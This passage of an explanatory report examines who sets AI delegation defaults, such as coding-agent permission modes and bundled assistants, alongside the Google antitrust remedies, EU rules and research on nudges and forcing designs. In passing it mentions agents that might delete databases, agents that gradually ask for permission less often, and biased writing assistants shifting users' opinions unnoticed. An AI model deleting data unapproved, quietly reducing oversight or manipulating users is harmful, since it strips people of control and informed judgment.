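The comparison so far covers only the user's gains and losses, but delegation also affects people who never see the setting. A patient whose doctor uses AI drafts may get a quicker reply or a wrong one. Websites lose visitors when Google answers a question itself. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, many decisions to delegate that are each sensible on their own could together weaken everyone's influence over society.

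We can include effects on other people in the calculation if we can put a value on them. In the version of the agent example where 34% of users never consider the setting, a default of 0.2 costs users an average of 42 cents more than a default of 0.5, but also lowers average delegation from 0.5 to about 0.4. If full delegation by one user harmed other people by more than about $4, the default of 0.2 would be better overall. If it helped them by the same amount, a default of 0.8 would be better overall. Without the inattentive users, average delegation would be 0.5 under every arrangement in the table, so effects on others that rise in proportion to delegation wouldn't change the ranking.

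Nobody has a good estimate of the equivalent of that $4 for any AI product. A figure per user may not make sense for the largest harms, such as a gradual loss of human influence, because the harm would depend on how many other people were delegating.

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell also analyse defaults when one person's choice affects others. When those effects are large, the best default shifts from what most people want toward what benefits others. It stops short of the extreme because people leave a default that is too far from what suits them. Many Claude Code users, for example, turned off the old default's prompts altogether. If the default had asked about fewer actions, more users might have kept checking the ones that could hurt somebody else.

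## Who sets the defaults, and what limits them?

A company may know which default is best for its users and still choose another that earns more. Other parties may also be able to set or override the same default.

### Who can set an agent's permission mode

Suppose the programmer in Chicago takes a job at a bank that gives her Claude Code on a company laptop. Whether the agent asks before acting would then depend on more than her preference.

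| Party | What it can set | Can the programmer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (Anthropic) | How readily the model stops to ask when it is unsure | Only by watching how the agent behaves |
| Application maker (also Anthropic) | Which modes exist and which one a session starts in | Yes, if she checks the mode |
| Maker of the operating system | Whether a program needs permission to open certain folders | Yes, when a prompt appears |
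| The bank's administrator | One mode for the whole firm | She can see that she can't change it, but perhaps not why |
| The programmer | The mode for her own sessions, if the administrator allows it | Yes |
| Regulator | A minimum of human oversight for some uses | Only if somebody tells her |

Each party can choose only from the options the others have left open. If the administrator fixes manual mode for everyone, the user gets the prompts whether or not she reads them. If Anthropic removed manual mode from the product, neither the user nor the administrator could bring it back.

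Administrators can be passive choosers too. When Anthropic extended auto mode to its company plans in September 2026, it became the default for everyone who hadn't picked a mode, unless their administrator changed the setting. If 70 out of 100 administrators never looked at the setting and each was responsible for 200 programmers, 14,000 people would start in auto mode without their employers considering it. Those programmers might assume that their IT department had approved the mode and treat the default as advice, even though nobody at the firm had chosen it.

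Google's Chrome browser already tells people when their organisation manages it. A coding agent could just as easily show whether the vendor, the employer or the user chose the current mode, and when. The bank's customers would still not see this information, even though the agent may be changing the software that handles their accounts.

### What each party wants

An AI company may gain revenue and data when people delegate more. In the antitrust case over Google's search contracts, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that Google got extra queries from being the default, which helped it improve its search engine and so attract more users.

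Liability can push a company the other way, toward asking for approval more often. If an agent might delete a database, its maker would rather be able to show that a person approved the command. But this doesn't give the company a reason to make sure that the person read the prompt. Revenue may therefore lead to too few prompts and liability to too many, and neither reliably leads a company to show only the few that people would pay attention to.

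The bank wants more work from its programmers, but it also bears the loss if an agent damages its systems, so it shares the programmer's interest in avoiding that damage. Their interests differ over her skills. If she can no longer write code without help, she will still have that problem in her next job, while the bank can hire someone else.

When users quickly notice a bad result and can easily leave, a company generally has good reason to choose a default that suits them. It has less reason when the harm builds up slowly or falls on other people. A phone maker's interests can also differ from its users' because it can sell the choice of default to the highest bidder.

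### How Google bought search defaults

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024) reports his finding that Google's contracts closed off a substantial part of the market to rivals.

The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* describes two kinds of contract Google had with makers of Android phones. One required manufacturers that wanted the Google Play Store on their phones to preload Google Search and Chrome as well. The other gave manufacturers and mobile carriers a share of Google's advertising revenue for preinstalling its search engine, and some of these contracts barred them from preinstalling or promoting a rival. Google also paid Apple and Mozilla to make its search engine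 the default in their browsers. Google's partners usually renewed their contracts without seriously considering a rival.

Selling the default doesn't necessarily give users the best product. Suppose 50% of phone owners will use an AI assistant if it is the default and 10% will use it if it isn't. If the maker of assistant A earns $12 a year from each user, being the default is worth 0.4 × $12, or $4.80 per phone each year. If the maker of assistant B earns $6 a year from each user, the default is worth only $2.40 to that company. A's maker can outbid B's even if most people would prefer B after trying both. A's maker can also bid more if users delegate more of their shopping to A and the company takes a commission.

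The phone maker will turn down A's money only if a worse assistant would cost it enough phone sales.

### What the judgment says about AI assistants

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and entered the judgment in December. He extended it to AI because chatbots can answer many of the questions people type into search engines, and he didn't want Google to use its dominance in search to win the AI market too.

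The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from making a phone company preload Gemini in order to get the Play Store or any other Google app. Google also may not pay a company to leave out rival assistants. It can't make payments for putting Gemini on one phone depend on what the manufacturer puts on another, so a manufacturer could sell some phones with Gemini and others with a competitor.

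Google had asked for looser rules on AI that would have let it, for example, license Maps only to companies that also distributed Gemini. It argued that it had no market power in AI assistants and that Microsoft attached similar conditions to Copilot. Mehta found no evidence of that. He added that the remedies were meant to let others compete, not to keep Google level with its competitors.

Every placement contract must also end within a year. Google had proposed multi-year contracts that its partners could leave annually without a penalty. The two arrangements formally give a phone maker almost the same freedom, but they have opposite defaults. A partner that did nothing would have stayed with Google under the company's proposal, whereas under the judgment the contract ends unless both sides sign a new one. Mehta expected rivals to prepare bids because they would know when each contract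 was due to end.

However, Google can still pay to be the default. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, Mehta refused to ban payments because a ban would likely harm phone makers, carriers and browser developers. They would have had to keep Google without being paid or accept less lucrative deals with someone else. If most had kept Google, users would have had the same default and Google would have saved billions of dollars.

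The judgment also doesn't stop Google from making its own search engine the default in Chrome. Among AI products, it covers only those that have answering questions on a wide variety of topics as a main function. Mehta chose that definition partly because a broader one would have included AI features in Gmail, Photos and Drive. The judgment therefore affects whose assistant comes with a phone, but not whether Gmail's summaries are on by default or whether an agent asks before it buys something.

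### Where the case stands

The judgment took effect in February 2026 and will last six years unless the court ends or extends it. Both sides have appealed. In July, the government's lawyers asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states in the case want a ban on paying for defaults. They argue that without one, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports.

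Google wants the whole search monopoly verdict overturned, arguing that competing on the merits never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Google and the Department of Justice jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In the trial court, Google is also disputing how to carry out the remedies.

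Critics think the judgment is too weak. In *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, Sharma (2025) argues that the judgment won't open up the market because Google can keep buying the default position for both search and AI. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) makes a similar complaint after a second judge declined to break up Google's advertising business. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

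The search-engine experiment partly supports the critics, since most Google users kept Google even when they had to choose. But habits around AI assistants are newer. Many people who were paid to use Bing for two weeks kept it afterwards, so a company that becomes the default while people are trying their first assistant may keep those users without further payment. If so, the one-year limit matters most in the next few years.

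### Deals that put assistants on phones

AI companies are competing for places on phones. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung every month since January to preinstall Gemini. In his December opinion, Mehta treated the Samsung agreement as a sign that his 2024 ruling was already changing how Google wrote its contracts.

A company can get its AI assistant onto a phone without it becoming the default. In 2025, the AI search company Perplexity made a deal to put its assistant on Motorola phones. A Perplexity executive testified that Motorola's obligations to Google had prevented Motorola from making Perplexity the default assistant.

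In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that a new version of Apple's assistant, Siri, would use Google's Gemini models. In this deal Apple is buying a model rather than selling a position on its phones, and a person who talks to Siri may not know which company trained the model. By contrast, when Apple connected Siri to ChatGPT in December 2024, Siri asked users by default before it passed on a question, so they could see that another company was involved and could refuse.

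### Choice screens in Europe

The European Union has tried active choice instead. Under its Digital Markets Act, the largest technology companies must show some users a choice screen, where they pick from a list of competing products. These screens have appeared for browsers and search engines since March 2024. The requirement can also extend to virtual assistants, but only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated the company's own assistant under the law. The Commission had designated no assistants when the first screens appeared.

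Mehta refused to order choice screens in the United States. According to the California Lawyers Association, he thought courts shouldn't redesign products, and he noted that Europe's screens had not changed competition.

That point is fair about competition but weaker about users. In the simulation based on the search-engine experiment, requiring everyone to choose barely changed Google's market share but still left users better off.

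A choice screen for AI assistants would also leave it to each company to decide when its assistant asks for permission. Someone who chose ChatGPT over Gemini would still get OpenAI's default. To let users decide, the screen would need a second question about how much the assistant may do alone.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp and then changed the app's terms to keep rival AI assistants off it. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. Meta offered to let competitors back in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee too high for them to stay in business.

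On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and that Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, objecting that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

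The Commission later published its full decision. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

B.T.'s *EU-Kommissionen pålægger Meta at åbne for konkurrerende AI-assistenter* (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, who oversees competition policy at the Commission, said the order would let people choose an assistant without someone else deciding for them. That is only partly true, because Meta AI still comes with WhatsApp and users have to look for the other assistants the order makes available.

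In July 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case about Meta adding its assistant to WhatsApp by default, without users having asked for it.

### Laws about the default itself

Competition law mostly affects which company becomes the default. Several European laws deal with how companies may set defaults, but they were written mainly to protect data or prevent deception.

| Law | What it requires | Does it limit delegation? |
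|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 25 | By default, companies may process only the personal data they need for each purpose | Only indirectly |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms may not use their design to deceive or manipulate people | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk AI systems | Yes, for those systems |
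| Digital Fairness Act (planned) | Likely to cover manipulative design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel | Probably not directly |

Privacy rules can reduce delegation when a feature needs extra data, and are a likely reason Google leaves Gmail's smart features off by default in Europe. But Article 25 of the GDPR has little effect on a coding agent's permission mode, because the agent may process the same files whether or not it asks for permission.

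Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. For example, it protects a loan applicant rather than the bank employee who delegates the decision to a machine.

The ban on manipulative design applies to platforms such as social networks and online marketplaces, so it probably doesn't cover an email program or a coding agent. Even on a platform, a company that explained an opt-out default clearly and made it easy to turn off would have a good chance of complying, no matter how much the default increased delegation. American consumer protection law also focuses on whether terms are clear and leaving is easy, as in the Amazon Prime case.

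Article 14 of the AI Act is the only one of the four that directly concerns how much control people keep. It applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. If the programmer's bank used AI to score loan applicants in Europe, people would have to be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But it generally requires only that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision, so a company could comply and still make automatic action the default.

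The law is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Neither the user nor her employer can switch off this limit on delegation, though the two people could still confirm matches out of habit.

The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

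The Digital Fairness Act could fill some of the gaps in consumer law. In a 2025 consultation on the Act, the Commission asked about manipulative and addictive design, unfair personalisation and subscriptions. Rules on these might make it easier to refuse a bundled AI feature that raises the price, as Copilot did, but wouldn't necessarily affect how much an agent does once somebody has accepted it.

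### Can customers make companies change a default?

Companies sometimes reverse a default without a regulator's order. In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that regularly saves images of a user's screen so the user can search them later. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new line of computers, but made it opt-in within weeks after security researchers objected. Mozilla also moved up the release of an off switch for Firefox's AI features after a backlash, though it left some of them on by default.

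Other companies try to attract people who dislike AI. The search engine DuckDuckGo lets people turn off its AI answers and has a separate web address where they are off by default. The browser maker Vivaldi said in 2025 that it would not add a chatbot or AI summaries for the time being.

A simple example shows how much pressure such rivals can apply. Suppose a browser company earns $30 a year from each user, and an AI feature adds $2 for each user who keeps it on. Turning it on for everyone increases earnings unless more than about 6% of users leave. If 1% leave, the company loses 32 cents per original user, compared with what it would earn if everyone stayed and kept the feature on. If it offers an off switch and those people use it instead of leaving, it loses only 2 cents.

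Adding an off switch in response to a protest therefore costs the company little, while turning the feature off by default could cost it most of the $2 if few people would turn the feature on. That may be why companies often respond to a backlash by making a feature easier to refuse. Google has less need to do even this for AI Overviews, because few people leave its search engine.

Market pressure is even weaker at work. The programmer can change her browser at home, but she can't easily stop using the agent her bank has chosen without quitting her job. The administrator who could change the agent may never see the prompts or the code.

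People also have to notice a change before they can protest. Many were furious about AI in Firefox, but hardly anyone noticed when researchers removed AI Overviews from their searches. An agent that gradually asks for permission less often doesn't add anything to the screen, so customers are more likely to force a company to withdraw an annoying button than to make its agent ask as often as it used to.

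## Is it legitimate to steer people toward keeping control?

Customers rarely push a company to make its agent check with them more often, so a regulator, an employer or a cautious company might set defaults that lead people to delegate less. Some of those people would rather delegate more, so whoever sets the defaults owes them a good reason.

### Five measures

The programmer's bank could use several measures to keep its staff in control of their AI agents.

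| Measure | If she does nothing | How she gets out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for high-stakes tasks | The agent leaves live systems alone | Turn the permission on |
| Permissions that expire | The agent starts asking again after three months | Renew the permission |
| A pause before irreversible acts | The agent waits ten minutes, then deletes the files | Skip the pause |
| Writing her own answer first | She gets no AI draft | Write something |
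| Periodic prompts to take a task back | The agent keeps the task | Dismiss the prompt |

The pause protects her only if she is watching, because the deletion goes ahead when the time runs out. Having to write first is a requirement rather than a nudge, because she can't get the draft any other way. It is much easier to defend if she chose to switch it on, like the learner who told an assistant not to write complete code.

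### The case for steering

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They also argue that some influence is unavoidable, because somebody has to decide what a product does for people who never change its settings, and might as well pick something that helps them.

The argument that some default is unavoidable is weaker when a company could require an active choice. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviews 61 studies, including one in which a mock government website offered people an electronic identity card. When people had to choose, 46% took the card, compared with 74% when the site had preselected it. The designers could have left both options blank, so they can't use that argument to defend the extra 28 percentage points.

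Active choice also steers people. Lemken describes bus passengers who could pay to offset their carbon emissions. Requiring them to answer yes or no raised the share who paid from 17.7% to 26.5%, perhaps because saying no made them feel guilty.

Active choice also cannot settle everything an agent does. If a question comes up while the programmer is at lunch, the agent must either wait or act, so Thaler and Sunstein are right that a default is unavoidable in that case. But on her first day, the bank could ask her which permission mode she wants instead of choosing one for her.

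Whether people would judge themselves better off with more control depends on the task. Most developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical code, but few Americans asked for the right to approve what AI does when they described how it should handle everyday tasks.

A stronger argument is that regaining control may be harder than starting to delegate later. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people would prefer to delegate a task, 20 would not, and everyone keeps the default for a year before changing it. Having the wrong setting costs each person $50, and those who delegated against their preference must also relearn the task. Defaulting to control costs 80 × $50, or $4,000. Defaulting to delegation costs 20 × ($50 + the cost of relearning), which is more than $4,000 if relearning costs over $150 per person. If 95 out of 100 people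 want to delegate, control is the better default only if relearning costs over $900 per person.

The evidence on relearning is mixed. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better while they had it and worse afterwards. But it also cites experiments in which writing with AI improved people's later work without it, because they learned from its examples. The argument therefore supports steering for skills that fade and are slow to rebuild, but barely supports it for tasks such as booking meeting rooms.

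Delegation also affects other people, and protecting them isn't paternalism. If the bank has its programmers approve changes to the payment system by default, it does so to protect its customers. Gradual disempowerment would be the extreme case of delegation harming others. But the bank can't justify a default that protects others as serving the programmer "as judged by herself", and it should tell her whom the default protects. If the danger to customers is real, it should also explain why she may opt out.

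### Whose will prevails?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that nudges threaten autonomy, even when people would have chosen just as badly without them. They write that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", in a passage Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* On their view, it matters that the bank arranged the programmer's options to change what she does.

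The best reply is that companies have already shaped most AI settings deliberately, so a bank that replaces a vendor's default with its own is replacing one influence with another. Lemken cites the related view that a public nudge is more legitimate when it competes with nudges from marketers. But this reply only justifies offsetting the vendor's influence, and asking people to choose a setting themselves might do that just as well.

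Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, note that laypeople expect nudges to reduce autonomy. But how free people feel is a poor test of autonomy. Most people who wrote with a biased AI assistant noticed nothing wrong, and their opinions shifted anyway.

In 2012 the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff raised a different objection, that nudging gives governments arbitrary power, because nothing makes officials follow the interests of the people they steer. The companies that now set most AI defaults have the same kind of power, and it would be no less arbitrary if employers held it instead. The bank might require approval prompts mainly so that it can blame the programmer when something goes wrong.

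Sugden, who doubts that people have a rational inner self to consult, would respect their choices as they are. In his view, a tired programmer who lets an agent answer her email doesn't need to be corrected. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, shares Sugden's doubts but thinks some paternalistic nudges can be justified.

Sugden's objection is strong against overriding a choice someone has made, but weaker against changing a setting they have never looked at and can change back.

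### Does a default still work if people know about it?

The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark" but are acceptable only if anyone who wants to can unmask them. If both claims are true, whoever sets a default has to choose between honesty and effectiveness.

Experiments have mostly failed to find this trade-off. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. In the 55 comparisons that measured what people did, open nudges worked slightly better than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. After corrections for unpublished results, the estimates ranged from −0.09 to 0.40, so the advantage may not be real. Most of the research concerns defaults, but only two comparisons came from field studies.

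In an experiment that Lemken describes, people gave an average of €1.82 to a climate fund when there was no default and €2.95 when the researchers had preselected an amount. When the researchers added a message that the preselected amount might influence their decision, people gave about €3.

There are exceptions, in which disclosing a nudge weakened or strengthened its effect. In one experiment reported in *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), a disclosure cut the share of people who gave part of a bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that announcing a digital default made people more likely to follow it, which makes sense if people take the default as advice. *Nudgeability*, a review of when nudges work, describes experiments in which a default selection of university courses had more effect when students knew the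 university had chosen it.

Many participants don't take in the disclosure, however. In several studies Michaelsen reviews, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two others, about a third of people noticed a preselected option on their own, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out.

Telling people about a default can do only so much to protect their autonomy. If they behave the same way after reading a notice, they may be happy with the default, or the notice may not have helped them resist it. Asking a randomly selected group to choose without a default could show which explanation is right.

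### Do designs that force thought work?

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them in an online experiment with 199 Americans. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, and for a quarter of the meals it named the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either.

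| Picking the ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forced thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow bad advice, but people without AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. The designs raised accuracy by 19 points on those meals, which were a quarter of the total, but by only one point overall, so accuracy must have fallen by about five points on the other meals. People who stopped to think seem to have rejected some good advice as well.

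Participants found the forcing designs more complex but said they would like to use them almost as much as the others (3.62 compared with 3.78 out of 5, a gap that could be due to chance). However, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses a design by user ratings may therefore pick the one that protects people least from the AI's mistakes.

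Su and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a way to make people write before they get a draft. They had 398 people write essays about the four-day week. One group had a standard chatbot. Another started with a chatbot that coached them, and had to state a position and an argument for it in their essay before they could switch to a chatbot that wrote text.

AI text made up 27% of the essays in the group that had to write first, compared with 47% in the group with the standard chatbot. The write-first group spent nearly five minutes longer writing, but saved about the same amount of time on a second task, checking passages for errors without AI. They reported more effort but no more disruption, and they were not clearly better at judging the passages.

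The delay may have mattered more than the writing. A third group could switch to AI text after a similar wait, whatever they had written, and it made up only 25% of their essays. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers recruited this group later and a timer fault kept 14 people from getting AI text. The default may also explain part of the effect. The chatbot stayed in coaching mode until the writer switched it, and only 46 of the 98 people who had earned access to AI text asked for it.

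Asking people questions about an AI's plan has been less successful. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People who had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps. But neither group clearly differed from people who got no questions, and participants rated the less effective questions as more helpful. The assumptions group's feedback was the most accurate in the raw figures but the least accurate after adjustment for differences between participants, so the study provides only weak support for either design.

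*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six kinds of friction on 24 people. One made users draft a reply before the chatbot gave its own, another limited the chatbot to one sentence at a time, and a third let it only ask questions. All six made the work slower and harder but also made people feel more ownership of what they wrote. The same constraint could help one person and obstruct another, depending on what they were trying to do.

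Short experiments like these can't show whether people keep thinking after months of the same demand. Approval prompts are also meant to make people think, but most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands anyway. The closest evidence on expiring permissions is that many subscribers dropped a service when their bank card was replaced. This suggests that an expiry date can remind people of a forgotten choice, but not that they will choose well.

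### Who pays for the friction?

Making people start without AI can help or harm their work, depending on how much time they have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write a reasoned decision. With 30 minutes, people who started on their own wrote better essays than people who had an AI chatbot from the start. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. A rule that the programmer must write first could improve her work on a quiet day and make it worse before a deadline.

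Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether their designs helped everyone equally. When the AI was wrong, a forcing design raised how often people who enjoy demanding thought got both the ingredient and the best substitute right, from 2% to 11%. For everyone else the figure rose from 3% to 6%, though that increase could be due to chance. Both groups got much better at picking the ingredient alone, so the inequality appeared only in the harder task.

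For some disabled people, friction can make a tool unusable. One of Chen and Gero's designs blurred the chatbot's reply unless the user held down four keys near the corners of the keyboard, which takes two hands. Another hid the text again after 15 seconds, which could be too soon for a slow reader. These were research prototypes, but ordinary prompts can be a burden too. If the programmer answers a prompt in two seconds and a colleague who controls his computer with his eyes needs 20, then 40 prompts take her 80 seconds and him more than 13 minutes.

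Delegation can also give people control they didn't have before. Someone who can't fill in forms by herself may have depended on a relative to do it when it suited the relative. With an AI agent, she decides what to send and when. If she followed a prompt to take the task back, she would in practice have to depend on the relative again.

Steering toward control can therefore mean steering toward whatever people did before AI, which wasn't always better. One way to check for this bias is to imagine that the AI arrangement came first. If automated reviewers had always checked an agent's commands, few people would want to replace them with tired programmers who catch far fewer dangerous commands. But if agents had always sent emails without showing them to anyone, many people would still welcome a chance to read them first. By this test, the case for control holds for emails but not for routine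 commands.

### Training people or making rules

Grüne-Yanoff and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig have argued for boosts, which improve people's ability to decide and leave the decision to them. For example, the bank could spend an hour teaching programmers to recognise commands that delete data. Boosts avoid most of the objections about autonomy, and programmers keep the skill when they change jobs or the vendor changes a default.

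But she has to want to learn it and remember to use it when she is busy. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which making doctors stop and think as they decided improved diagnosis more than teaching them about biases beforehand. Warnings didn't protect people from biased writing assistants either. Boosts probably work best when people can practise and see their mistakes, which is rarely possible when the mistake is a dangerous command that nobody noticed.

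A rule doesn't depend on anyone's attention or motivation. For example, the bank could require two people to approve any change to its payment system. A rule suits cases where delegation endangers others, because it protects customers even if the programmer would have opted out. But it treats experts and beginners the same, and the two people may still approve changes without reading them. A nudge or a boost is easier to justify where the main risk is to the programmer's own skills.

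### When is steering defensible?

Whoever steers people toward keeping control should do it openly. The bank should tell the programmer that it chose the setting, which way the setting steers her and whether the aim is to protect her, its customers or itself. The disclosure experiments suggest that telling her this will weaken the setting's effect only a little. The bank should also check that staff understand the notice, since many participants in those experiments did not understand theirs.

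Leaving the default should be easy. In a laboratory experiment that Lemken describes, 59% of people gave the maximum donation when they had to solve small puzzles to refuse it, compared with 34% when refusing took no effort. In another study, parents had to telephone a school to change their child's lunch. All of them kept an unhealthy default menu, and when the school reversed the default, 98% kept the healthy one. Neither result shows what the parents wanted. Lemken argues that defaults that are this hard to leave shouldn't count as nudges.

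*Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of friction in AI design tools, similarly concludes that friction should be "a nudge, not a trap". The programmer should be able to opt out with one click, and the software should remember her choice. Her colleague who types with his eyes should be able to turn off a prompt without explaining his disability. If the bank thinks nobody should be able to opt out, because customers would be in danger, it should defend the measure as a mandatory rule.

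There should also be evidence that the measure gives people real control, which the number of prompts they see doesn't show. The bank could tell staff that it runs tests, then occasionally plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and count how many people refuse it. If nearly all of them approve it, the prompt takes up their time and protects almost nobody, so the bank should redesign or drop it.

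Finally, a named person or team should be accountable for the default. They should publish the reasons for it, review the results on a fixed date and have the power to change it. Staff need a way to challenge the decision, especially those the friction burdens most. The bank would still have power over its programmers, but that power would be less arbitrary. If the prompts turn out mainly to shift blame, whoever is accountable would have to justify them to the people who answer them.
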